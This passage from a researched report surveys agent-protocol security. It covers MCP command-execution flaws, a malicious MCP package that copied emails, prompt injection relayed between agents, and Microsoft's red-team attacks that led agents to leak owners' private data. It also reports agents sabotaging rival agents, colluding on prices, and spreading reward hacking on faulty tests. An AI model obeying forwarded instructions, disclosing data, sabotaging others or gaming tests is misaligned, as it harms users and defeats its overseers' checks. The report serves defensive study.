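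Anthropic's position has some merit, because a client cannot start a local program without running a command, and any programming language lets a careless developer pass untrusted text to the operating system. Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited his own company's MCP server after reading OX's work, wrote in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the headline makes the flaw sound broader than the technical finding supports. Connecting to an ordinary local server with fixed settings does not expose the user to this attack.

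Anthropic's answer is weak because competent developers kept getting this wrong. Flowise's team knew about the danger and built a filter, which OX got around in one step. OX also lists the MCP Inspector flaw among earlier cases with the same root cause, so even Anthropic's developers had let untrusted requests choose the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggested a fixed list of permitted commands, or a setting with "unsafe" in its name that developers would have to switch on. The setting would have warned the developers of a bad application with little inconvenience to anyone else, though it would not have made the application safe.

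### How shared code spreads a flaw

Few developers write an MCP client from scratch. An application may use LangChain's library, which passes the server settings to Anthropic's SDK, which runs the command. The application inherits this behaviour even if its developers have never read the SDK's code. OX traced the same behaviour through more than 200 open-source projects.

The saving that made MCP attractive, 110 implementations instead of 1,000 custom connectors, can also help attackers. A mistake in one custom connector usually stays there, and an attacker has to find mistakes in the others separately. If the 110 implementations rest on a few common kits, an attacker who learns of one dangerous pattern can search for it in all of them.

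A fix to shared code can also reach many users. The maintainer of mcp-remote fixed the flaw in that program, which protected everyone who installed the new version. But Anthropic did not treat the command-running behaviour as a bug, so each affected project had to add its own protection. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT did so, Upsonic added only a warning, and several others had released no fix when OX published its advisory.

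### Attacks on real users

Criminals have also used MCP in real attacks, not just tests. The earliest well-documented case involved Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Someone copied the code of Postmark's MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, had one extra line that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker.

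The security company Koi discovered the change and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of malicious software, describes the same theft of email. The attack resembled a rug pull, but the attacker changed only the server's code, so a host that warned users about altered tool descriptions would have given no warning. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

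The number of victims is uncertain. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total before removal at just over 1,643 downloads. The weekly rate can't have lasted long if that is right, and some downloads may have come from automated systems, so Koi's estimate could be far too high.

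In February 2026, attackers used MCP as one part of a larger operation. They published at least 19 npm packages, some with slightly misspelled names of popular packages, for developers to install by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that the packages stole login details, spread through the victims' own accounts and added rogue MCP servers, which the victims had not chosen to install, to the settings of their AI assistants. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026), a separate analysis of the packages, also reports the added server.

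A much bigger outbreak followed in August, when a new version of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that steals developers' credentials, got into more than 440 npm packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) traced one copy to an entry in the official MCP registry, for a server called V.A.P.E. The package listed there was clean, but the entry also linked to a code repository with altered settings files, and opening that repository in Claude Code or VS Code ran the malware. OX found more than 3,800 public repositories containing stolen credentials. That count covers all recent versions of Shai-Hulud, so it doesn't show how many victims, if any, came from the MCP entry.

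### What scans of public servers found

Individual cases reveal little about how common weak servers are. Several groups have scanned large numbers of servers, and most analysed published code or registry entries without running anything. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) instead tested live servers on the public internet in July 2026. The results given here for the 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues are taken from a summary by Huang and colleagues.

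| Study | What it examined | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Open-source servers | 1,899 | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities, 5.5% with signs of tool poisoning |
| *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | Servers in six registries | 67,057 | 833 vulnerable (1.2%), 18 with suspicious descriptions (0.03%) |
| Kraishan | Code of servers in the official registry | 14,353 | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% after correction |
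| Padilla | Live servers on the public internet | 414 | 91.8% without OAuth, 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

The rates differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Most of Kraishan's high-severity findings were servers open to the network without a login, which another researcher might not count as a vulnerability in the code. The first two rates for tool poisoning differ by a factor of about 200, which is probably due more to how the researchers detected suspicious text than to differences between the servers.

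Automatic scanners also raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real. For command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, the share was 17%. He used these checks to lower his estimate of the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Even the lower figure would mean more than 1,000 of the servers he scanned.

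Padilla's tests came closer to what an attacker would do. He confirmed 640 live servers, probed 414 of them, and found 68 vulnerabilities, including database injection and ways to reach a cloud provider's internal systems. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so fewer than 68 servers may have been affected. He also found that 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, but they were not necessarily insecure, since a server that gives out weather forecasts may need no login and others may use a different kind of key. The 687 tools he found that could run system commands with no access controls are a greater concern.

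Padilla confirmed 464 of these servers in one round, and 41.6% of them were gone about three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Some were probably brief experiments with few users, and if so, the percentage of servers that are vulnerable overstates the danger to people.

Servers that stay online can change under the same name. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, for instance by rewriting a description. In a change closer to a rug pull, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host, and the protocol did not notify installed clients. The developers may only have switched hosting companies, but the registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so its data can't show whether that was the case. Servers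 with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. A server's popularity on GitHub was only a weak sign that it was safe.

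## False identities and passed-on instructions between agents

The rogue `postmark-mcp` package fooled people because it looked like a company's own product. An A2A agent can mislead other agents similarly, because its operator writes the Agent Card that they use to judge it. Once two agents are in contact, a hostile agent can plant instructions in the conversation. An honest agent can also pass on instructions that came from someone else.

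### False and misleading Agent Cards

Suppose the user has no preferred airline, so the travel assistant searches a catalogue for an agent that can get her to Barcelona. It finds an airline's card, which offers only that airline's flights, and a card for a "Global Flight Desk", advertised as booking any airline at the lowest fare without a fee. A model that picks the card that best matches the request will probably pick the second, and A2A does not check the claim. The Flight Desk's operator doesn't need a stolen password, because the agent has a valid certificate for its own domain. The assistant then sends the Flight Desk the user's name, dates and passport details. The operator could even buy her a real ticket from the airline so that she wouldn't notice anything wrong.

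An attacker can also copy an existing identity. In April 2025, the month A2A launched, Habler and colleagues listed ten threats to systems that use it, including these six:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | Publishes a forged card, for instance on a misspelled version of the airline's domain | The assistant sends her booking to an impostor |
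| Server impersonation | Redirects network traffic to a fake server | The same, even though the assistant used the right address |
| Poisoned Agent Card | Hides instructions in the card's names, descriptions, tags or examples | The assistant follows them while choosing an agent |
| Task replay | Captures a valid request and sends it again | The airline books and charges twice |
| Cross-agent task escalation | Looks through the available cards and submits tasks with forged credentials | A stranger cancels her flight |
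| Artifact tampering | Alters a result on its way back | Her confirmation shows the wrong flight |

The other four are malformed messages, disabled logs, compromised software components, and stolen or forged login tokens. Most of the ten would be familiar to anyone who secures ordinary web services. Only the poisoned card clearly depends on a language model, and it works much like a poisoned tool description.

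Habler and colleagues found these threats with MAESTRO, a method of dividing an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the community of interacting agents at the top, and looking for what could go wrong in each. They applied it to two imagined systems, one where agents from several vendors edit documents together and another where departments of one organization analyse sensitive data. They rated the likelihood of attack high for the first and medium to high for the second, and the impact high for both. These ratings are expert judgements about a protocol that was a few weeks old and had hardly any users.

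### Comparing four protocols

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, used a more formal method to compare MCP and A2A with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, a protocol whose agents negotiate how to communicate by exchanging documents. They examined 12 weaknesses in each protocol, four for each of three stages: setting up, operating and updating. Each weakness received a likelihood *L* and an impact *I* from 1 to 3, and the risk is their product:

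*R* = *L* × *I*

A product of 6 or 9 counts as high risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 1 or 2 as low. MCP and Agora received the worst ratings. A2A was in the middle, mainly because it uses OAuth, which makes agents harder to impersonate. ANP did best at the set-up stage because it gives each agent a cryptographic identifier that another agent cannot simply claim. In A2A, by contrast, an agent declares its own identity, and no global system prevents two agents from using the same name.

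The study also criticizes A2A for setting no strict limit on how long a login token stays valid, and notes that tokens often allow more than a single task needs. A thief who copied the travel assistant's token might therefore be able to use it for weeks, and for more than the Barcelona trip.

Anbiaee and colleagues based their ratings on the protocols' designs because there were few public deployments. Some of the ratings are open to dispute. For example, they assume that MCP agents share their whole context with tools, although under MCP's architecture the conversation is supposed to stay with the host. They also repeatedly argue that OAuth would keep the damage from an attack on A2A local. This is plausible for a stolen token, which gives a thief only the access it carries, but much less so when a legitimate agent forwards a hostile instruction, because each agent that forwards it uses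 its own valid token.

They backed up one of their ratings with an experiment on MCP. They connected a client to two servers that offered a payment tool with the same name. One server belonged to an approved payment company and the other to an attacker. The client had to authorize a payment through the approved company, and the researchers ran 100 trials under each condition:

| How the client chose | Condition | Payments sent to the attacker |
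|---|---|---|
| First tool in the list | Approved company listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First tool in the list | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match to the request | Approved company's description had signs of trustworthiness | 0 of 100 |
| Best match to the request | Attacker's description had them | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

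These numbers follow almost entirely from the rules the researchers gave the client. A program that always takes the first tool will do so 100 times out of 100, and a random choice between two tools will be wrong about half the time. The experiment shows that nothing built into MCP links a tool's name to its provider in a way that would have stopped the payment. It can't show how often a commercial assistant would make this mistake. Some software, such as Pydantic AI, rejects duplicate names.

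The researchers caution that the result does not carry over directly to A2A, where a client contacts another agent rather than choosing from a combined list of tools. But an assistant that picks an agent from a catalogue based on its description has a similar problem, and it hands over a whole task instead of a single call.

### Misuse of an open session

An assistant that has found the right agent is still exposed if an attacker later takes control of that agent. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one such attack, which it calls agent session smuggling. Underhill (2025) reported the technique on 3 November 2025 in *When AI Agents Go Rogue*. A malicious agent waits until another agent has opened a session with it, then hides instructions among the normal questions and answers. A2A lets agents remember recent exchanges so they can hold a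 coherent conversation, and the attack exploits this memory.

In the Barcelona booking, it could go like this:

1. The travel assistant opens a task with the airline's agent, which an attacker now controls.
2. The airline's agent pauses the task and asks whether the traveller will check a bag. The assistant answers.
3. It pauses again and asks for something the booking does not need, such as the traveller's other appointments that week, with a plausible reason.
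4. If the assistant complies, the airline's agent asks for more. If not, it tries a different reason.
5. It completes the booking and returns a genuine confirmation.

The user may see only the question about the bag and the confirmation. The assistant's login check does not help, because the assistant really is talking to the airline's agent.

Whoever writes a poisoned web page or tool description has to guess in advance what will work, because the text is fixed. A hostile agent can adjust each message based on the reply to the previous one, without a person writing the messages.

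### How a forwarded instruction gains authority

An honest agent can also pass on an attacker's instructions. If a stranger asks the airline's agent directly to cancel the user's flight, the agent should refuse, because the stranger has no valid token for her account. But if the stranger puts the same request in an email and the travel assistant follows it, the airline's agent receives the stranger's request with the user's authorization.

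The instruction can gain authority as it is passed on, because each agent acts as a confused deputy for the one before it, using its own credentials to carry out the request. If the assistant asks a travel-management agent at the user's employer to make the change, that agent contacts the airline with the company's credentials, which may cover every employee's bookings. The airline sees a request from a corporate customer but not the stranger's email behind it.

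Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) demonstrates multi-agent system (MAS) hijacking, an attack the company credits Triedman and colleagues with discovering. The attack is a variant of prompt injection that manipulates control flow, meaning which agent acts next and on what task. In Trail of Bits' example, a research assistant retrieves a malicious web page, and the attacker can then run code on the user's machine.

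This weakens a common precaution. A careful developer might let one agent read web pages and let another run programs, so that the agent most exposed to strangers' text can do little damage. The separation works only if the second agent treats requests from the first with suspicion. The same applies to the three capabilities that Willison warned against combining. If one agent reads strangers' messages, another has access to private files and a third sends email, no single agent has all three, but the group does as soon as its members do what the others ask. (Whether this makes it a new kind of risk or an old one with more steps is a separate dispute.)

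### Mohiuddin's findings

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, a security researcher, has studied what happens where MCP and agent-to-agent protocols meet. His term for an attack that crosses from one to the other is "protocol pivoting". *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone, whereas companies run several at once. It sets out three scenarios:

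- **From MCP to A2A.** An attacker gains a foothold through a tool, and the agent that uses the tool then delegates work to a second agent, which trusts it.
- **From A2A to MCP.** A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one and so gains the use of tools that it could not reach itself.
- **Through shared context.** Text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does through the other.

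Mohiuddin's work reached the general technology press in October 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, a Russian news report, he demonstrated chains in which one component receives an injected prompt and passes it on as an ordinary work instruction. This can happen while each component is doing its normal job. The next component may check the instruction less strictly than outside input because it comes from a trusted component. An MCP server at the end of the chain may store login details and have access to a company's internal systems.

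He also found a serious flaw at the end of such a chain. Google's MCP Toolbox is server software that lets agents send web requests, among other things. A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to go to another address. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the public record of the flaw, explains that versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 cleaned the user's input but followed redirects to any address. An attacker could therefore make the Toolbox contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Google credits Mohiuddin with the finding and scored its severity at 8 out of 10. Antipov reports that Google fixed it in version 1.5.0. A second flaw, in an MCP server from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a database-style query, but Antipov reports that its severity score was only 2.7.

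Google's record supports part of Mohiuddin's argument by listing a malicious prompt as one way to trigger the flaw. But unchecked redirects are an old type of mistake in web software, and exploiting this one would take only a single agent connected to the Toolbox. The two flaws are good evidence that a forwarded instruction could do damage when it arrives, but not that such instructions have travelled through chains of agents in real companies. Google's record lists no reported exploitation.

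### Microsoft's test of more than 100 agents

Several groups have tested how agents respond to one another's messages. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) cites *Prompt Infection* and *ClawWorm*, two experimental attacks in which hostile prompts spread among cooperating agents without further help from the attacker. It also cites *Agents of Chaos*, a live exercise in which researchers attacked a multi-agent system to find its weaknesses. The risks it covered included the influence of one agent on another.

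Microsoft's own test, published on 30 April 2026, used a larger and longer-running group. More than 100 agents shared an internal platform, each acting for a particular person. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each of them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, trade goods and pay one another. By the time of the test they had weeks of conversation history. The platform already had some protections. It limited agents' tool use, made them wait 30 minutes between posts, and blocked those with many downvotes from using some tools.

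Microsoft Research tried four attacks. In the first, the attacker sent one agent a message framed as a relay game, instructing it to retrieve private data from its owner's wallet, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. After six steps the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than 12 minutes until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the victims' owners had to pay for.

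The second attack was a smear campaign. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false warning about another agent's behaviour, then nudged a few more to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some agents invented supporting details. The agent that posted the warning wrote more than a third of the comments (108). One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and the posting agent's owner had not approved the warning.

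For the third attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same agent about an invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had exchanged messages with, a summary of each conversation and the number of messages. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which could affect everything it did afterwards. Others refused, one remarking that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied but does not give a rate.

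The fourth attack most resembles the forwarded email in the travel example. The attacker told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about the second agent's set-up and report back. The first agent wrote a friendlier and more detailed request in its own words, which removed every trace of the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed them on.

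That attack shows why screening messages for known hostile text would be hard. The text that reached the victim was new, polite and written by an agent with a clean record. An investigator who looked only at the victim's messages would have found that helpful agent, not the attacker.

Microsoft Research concludes that the reliability of a single agent does not predict how a network of agents will behave. It has since added a comparison to support this claim. In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that smaller models were vulnerable to prompt injection but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune, whereas even GPT-5 struggled in the network test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 come from different companies, and the two tests used different attacks. To measure the effect of the network itself, researchers would need to give the same model the same request twice, once from a stranger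 and once from a familiar agent.

Another limit of the test is that Microsoft describes individual cases, not repeated trials, so the results show what can happen more than how often it does. The agents communicated through forums and direct messages, so the results apply to agents that exchange messages in general and do not show a flaw in A2A. The attacker also asked openly for private data in the relay-game message. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the attacker got all six agents to obey without a clever disguise.

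### When an instruction spreads

A simple model, like one epidemiologists use for diseases, helps explain when an instruction will spread. Suppose each agent that obeys the instruction forwards it to *k* other agents, and a fraction *q* of those obey. Each obeying agent then leads to *kq* new ones on average, so starting from one agent, the expected number of new agents in round *n* is (*kq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The rounds get smaller until the spread stops if *kq* is below 1, and get larger if it is above 1.

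With *k* = 5, the outcome depends on whether *q* is above or below 0.2:

| Round | New agents if *q* = 0.1 (*kq* = 0.5) | New agents if *q* = 0.3 (*kq* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| Total after 10 rounds | 2 | 171 |

Tripling the share of agents that obey raises the total from 2 to 171, and the gap widens with every further round. A modest change in the agents' resistance could therefore stop or start an outbreak. Even when *q* is 0.3, the outbreak has about a 32% chance of dying out at some point, including a 17% chance that none of the first five agents obeys.

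In this model, an attack that works on only one agent in ten will still spread if each victim contacts more than ten others, and the attacker can set the number of contacts in the instruction. In Microsoft's relay game, each agent was told to forward the message to just one other. All six obeyed, so *kq* was exactly 1 and the message moved round the group without multiplying. It might have spread much faster if each agent had been told to forward it to five others, at least until the platform's limits stopped it. But six agents are too few to estimate *q* reliably. If each had a 60% chance of obeying, all six would still obey about 5% of the time.

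Real networks break most of the model's assumptions, including the assumption that every agent contacts the same number of others. Suppose that, out of 100 agents, 90 contact two others each and ten contact 32 each. The average is still five. But if the busy agents also receive proportionally more messages, 64% of all messages go to them, and the recipient of a message contacts about 21 others on average. With *q* = 0.1, *kq* is then about 2.1 instead of 0.5, and the instruction spreads. A travel-management agent that serves a whole company could be one of these busy agents.

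The model also treats each agent's response as independent, but agents that run on the same language model with similar instructions tend to have the same weaknesses. An average of 10% could mean that one agent in ten obeys every time and the rest never do. If the vulnerable agents mostly talk to each other, perhaps because they belong to one company, nearly all of them could be compromised while the rest of the network remains unaffected.

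Another assumption is that there are always new agents to contact. In a group of 100, an outbreak has to slow down as it runs out of new agents. But an agent that has already obeyed can obey again. In Microsoft's test, the same six agents kept passing the message around and running up costs.

Finally, *q* can change as the instruction spreads. Agents that rewrite it could make it more convincing, as with the "onboarding buddy", or garble it until it no longer works. In the smear campaign, each new comment made the false claim look better supported to the next agent that read it. Microsoft also saw early signs of resistance, with a small fraction of the agents taking up security-related habits, which limited how far the attacks spread.

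## Failures between agents without an attacker

Agents can also do harm without an attacker, even when each works for an honest owner and no message between them is hostile.

Such failures can occur even when nobody has deliberately connected the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another, even a shared file, as a link between them. They consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and AI start-ups, and found that few organizations had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026, though agents working for different employees could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

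### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues sorted these failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. They thought it was still unclear how advanced agents would communicate and cited MCP as one recent proposal, but they did not use it in their experiments.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Suppose two colleagues want to fly together to a conference in Barcelona, but she has a seat on the 08:10 flight and he has one on the 18:45. Each asks an AI assistant to put them on the same flight. Her assistant moves her to the 18:45 while his moves him to the 08:10, so they are still on different flights and have each paid a change fee.

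If both assistants tossed a coin to decide whether to switch, exactly one would switch half the time, and they would need two attempts on average. Assistants built on the same model may do worse, because they tend to make the same choice. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents started work on a shared computer game at the same time, and 18 of 30 chose the same name, `mvp-game-loop`, for a new branch of the code.

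Communication would solve the flight problem, since one assistant could say it will switch and the other could keep its booking. A2A provides a channel for that message, but the assistants first have to recognise that they need to coordinate, and a protocol cannot do this for them.

Agents may also follow incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American rules for letting an ambulance pass and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move to the opposite side. In simulations, the pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, so the result illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

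In this classification, conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In one low-stakes example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If 200 visitors' assistants each try to reserve ten tables in a part of Barcelona that has 600, the first 60 assistants take them all. Their users will need only 60 tables, so the other 140 visitors could have eaten out without making anyone worse off.

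A common protocol would make it easier for an assistant to hold bookings at several restaurants, because it would not need a separate connector for each. Neither MCP nor A2A limits how many bookings an assistant may hold, so the restaurants would need their own remedy, such as requiring a deposit.

Anthropic saw something similar when its agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

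In another experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to convert the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage each other, for example by shutting down rivals' programs or disabling their accounts. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic's account doesn't mention MCP or A2A. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained themselves in files and in notes attached to their code. A2A would let them do this more directly, but it has no rule for deciding whose task takes priority.

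Collusion is cooperation that people do not want and that usually harms others. Suppose two airlines fly from New York to Barcelona and each has an agent that sets its fares. Each agent learns that its rival matches any cut within minutes, so neither cuts, and the cheapest fare stays at $540 instead of falling to $440 as it would under competition. The user pays the extra $100 even though the travel assistant compares the airlines honestly.

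Simpler pricing software may have done this already. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 9% in markets with any competition and by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Language models did the same in a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight sellers with identical costs. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. An A2A connection could serve as the private channel, and investigators could then ask for the messages, but they would have no messages to find if the agents coordinated through public prices.

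Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Anthropic's results fit the first prediction. With 80 agents building a game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, and completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. The conflict results are mixed. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, but the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first.

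Fixing one of these failures can make another more likely. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to defer to their teammates may encourage collusion, and training them to compete may encourage conflict. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also organised the report by Hammond and colleagues.

The classification includes seven risk factors, which are conditions that make these failures more likely:

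| Risk factor | Meaning | How it could affect a traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | The airline's agent knows how many seats are left, but her assistant does not |
| Network effects | A small change to some agents or links can alter a whole network | One model update changes how thousands of assistants book |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices can favour bad conduct | People prefer assistants that overbook, because those always find a table |
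| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another can create feedback loops | Two pricing agents keep raising each other's fares |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe | A restaurant turns her away because it expects her assistant to cancel |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Several agents with one appointment each work out her whole schedule |
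| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack | A stranger's instruction reaches the airline through her assistant |

Feedback loops do not require advanced models. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

### Tools that interfere with one another

Microsoft's 2025 study *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own work less well together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task.

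In Microsoft's example, a team of agents can reach GitHub through its website, the command line or an MCP server. If one agent uses the website to switch to another branch of the code, the command line stays on the old branch. A second agent working from the command line may then edit the wrong version.

The researchers took MCP servers from two listing sites, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. After they removed duplicates and servers that were empty or would not start, 1,470 remained. Of the 12,643 tools in their catalogue, 775 (about 6%) shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was `search`, which 32 servers used. Nine servers had a tool called `send_message`.

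A collision matters only if someone connects both servers to the same agent. If a user picked ten of the 1,470 servers at random, the chance of getting at least two with a tool called `search` would be about 2%. Users don't choose at random, and someone who connects several research tools is much more likely to get a collision.

When two tools share a name, the effect depends on the host. OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each name. A prefix is not always enough. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found that Cursor added server names to its tools but still ran the first of two same-named tools in its list, even when the model had chosen the second. If the travel assistant's host did this with `send_message`, a private note to a colleague could go to the airline.

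Long tool lists cause a different problem because every description takes up space in the context window. Most servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and GitHub's had 91. At the time, OpenAI allowed developers up to 128 tools and recommended fewer than 20. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that prompts grew roughly in proportion to the number of tools. It also reported that Cursor and Cline capped the number at 40, which GitHub's full set would have exceeded on its own.

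Microsoft wrote that large tool sets can lower performance by up to 85% and long tool outputs by up to 91%. Both figures come from *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with context windows of 128,000 tokens. Adding irrelevant tools until the list grew from about 8,000 tokens to 120,000 lowered performance by 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the test. Lengthening a tool's output from 10,000 tokens to 80,000 lowered the models' ability to find an answer in it by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large.

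The upper figures are therefore the worst cases. Kate and colleagues also used general tests of function calling, not MCP servers, and the models are now old. Newer models probably perform better, but the size of some outputs would still be a problem. In Microsoft's tests, half of the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but 16 returned more than 128,000. One averaged 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5's context window can hold.

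Servers also often failed to flag errors. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag, or 59%, as describing an error. Many popular servers require a login, which limited what Microsoft could test, so the failures may not be typical of normal use. The missing flags are more worrying. If the travel company's server returned "no seats left" with `isError` set to false, a host that checked only the flag would treat the booking as successful.

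Some of these failures are ordinary bugs. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies 63 issues as problems with calling or running tools, whose causes include mismatched input formats and limits on simultaneous requests.

Microsoft tested servers one at a time and did not measure how often combinations of them made an agent fail. Its survey is good evidence that the conditions for interference are common, but it does not show how much harm they cause.

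MCP makes untested combinations easy, and it has no formal system for telling apart tools with the same name, which Microsoft wants it to add. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that MCP also doesn't specify how much text reaches the model. Developers can limit the text themselves while still using MCP. The agents in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) could use more than 18,000 tools through a single server that had only two, one to search for a tool and one to call it.

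With A2A, the airline's agent would keep its tools out of the travel assistant's context window, which would shorten the assistant's list of tools and avoid some name collisions. But the two agents could still have inconsistent information. For example, if the user changed her flight on the airline's website, her assistant could be working from the old booking.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

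An agent can also pick up bad conduct from another agent's work. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The agent was instructed not to tailor its code to the tests and to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

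When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any earlier work to copy. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent may tempt its teammates too. A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

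| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the overall figures mostly describe that model.

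An accepted cheat could encourage copying by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it, and the evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so apparent permission had an effect. But most agents still copied, and the cheat gave them working code for a test that no honest program could pass. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

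To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. In networks where no agent posted warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

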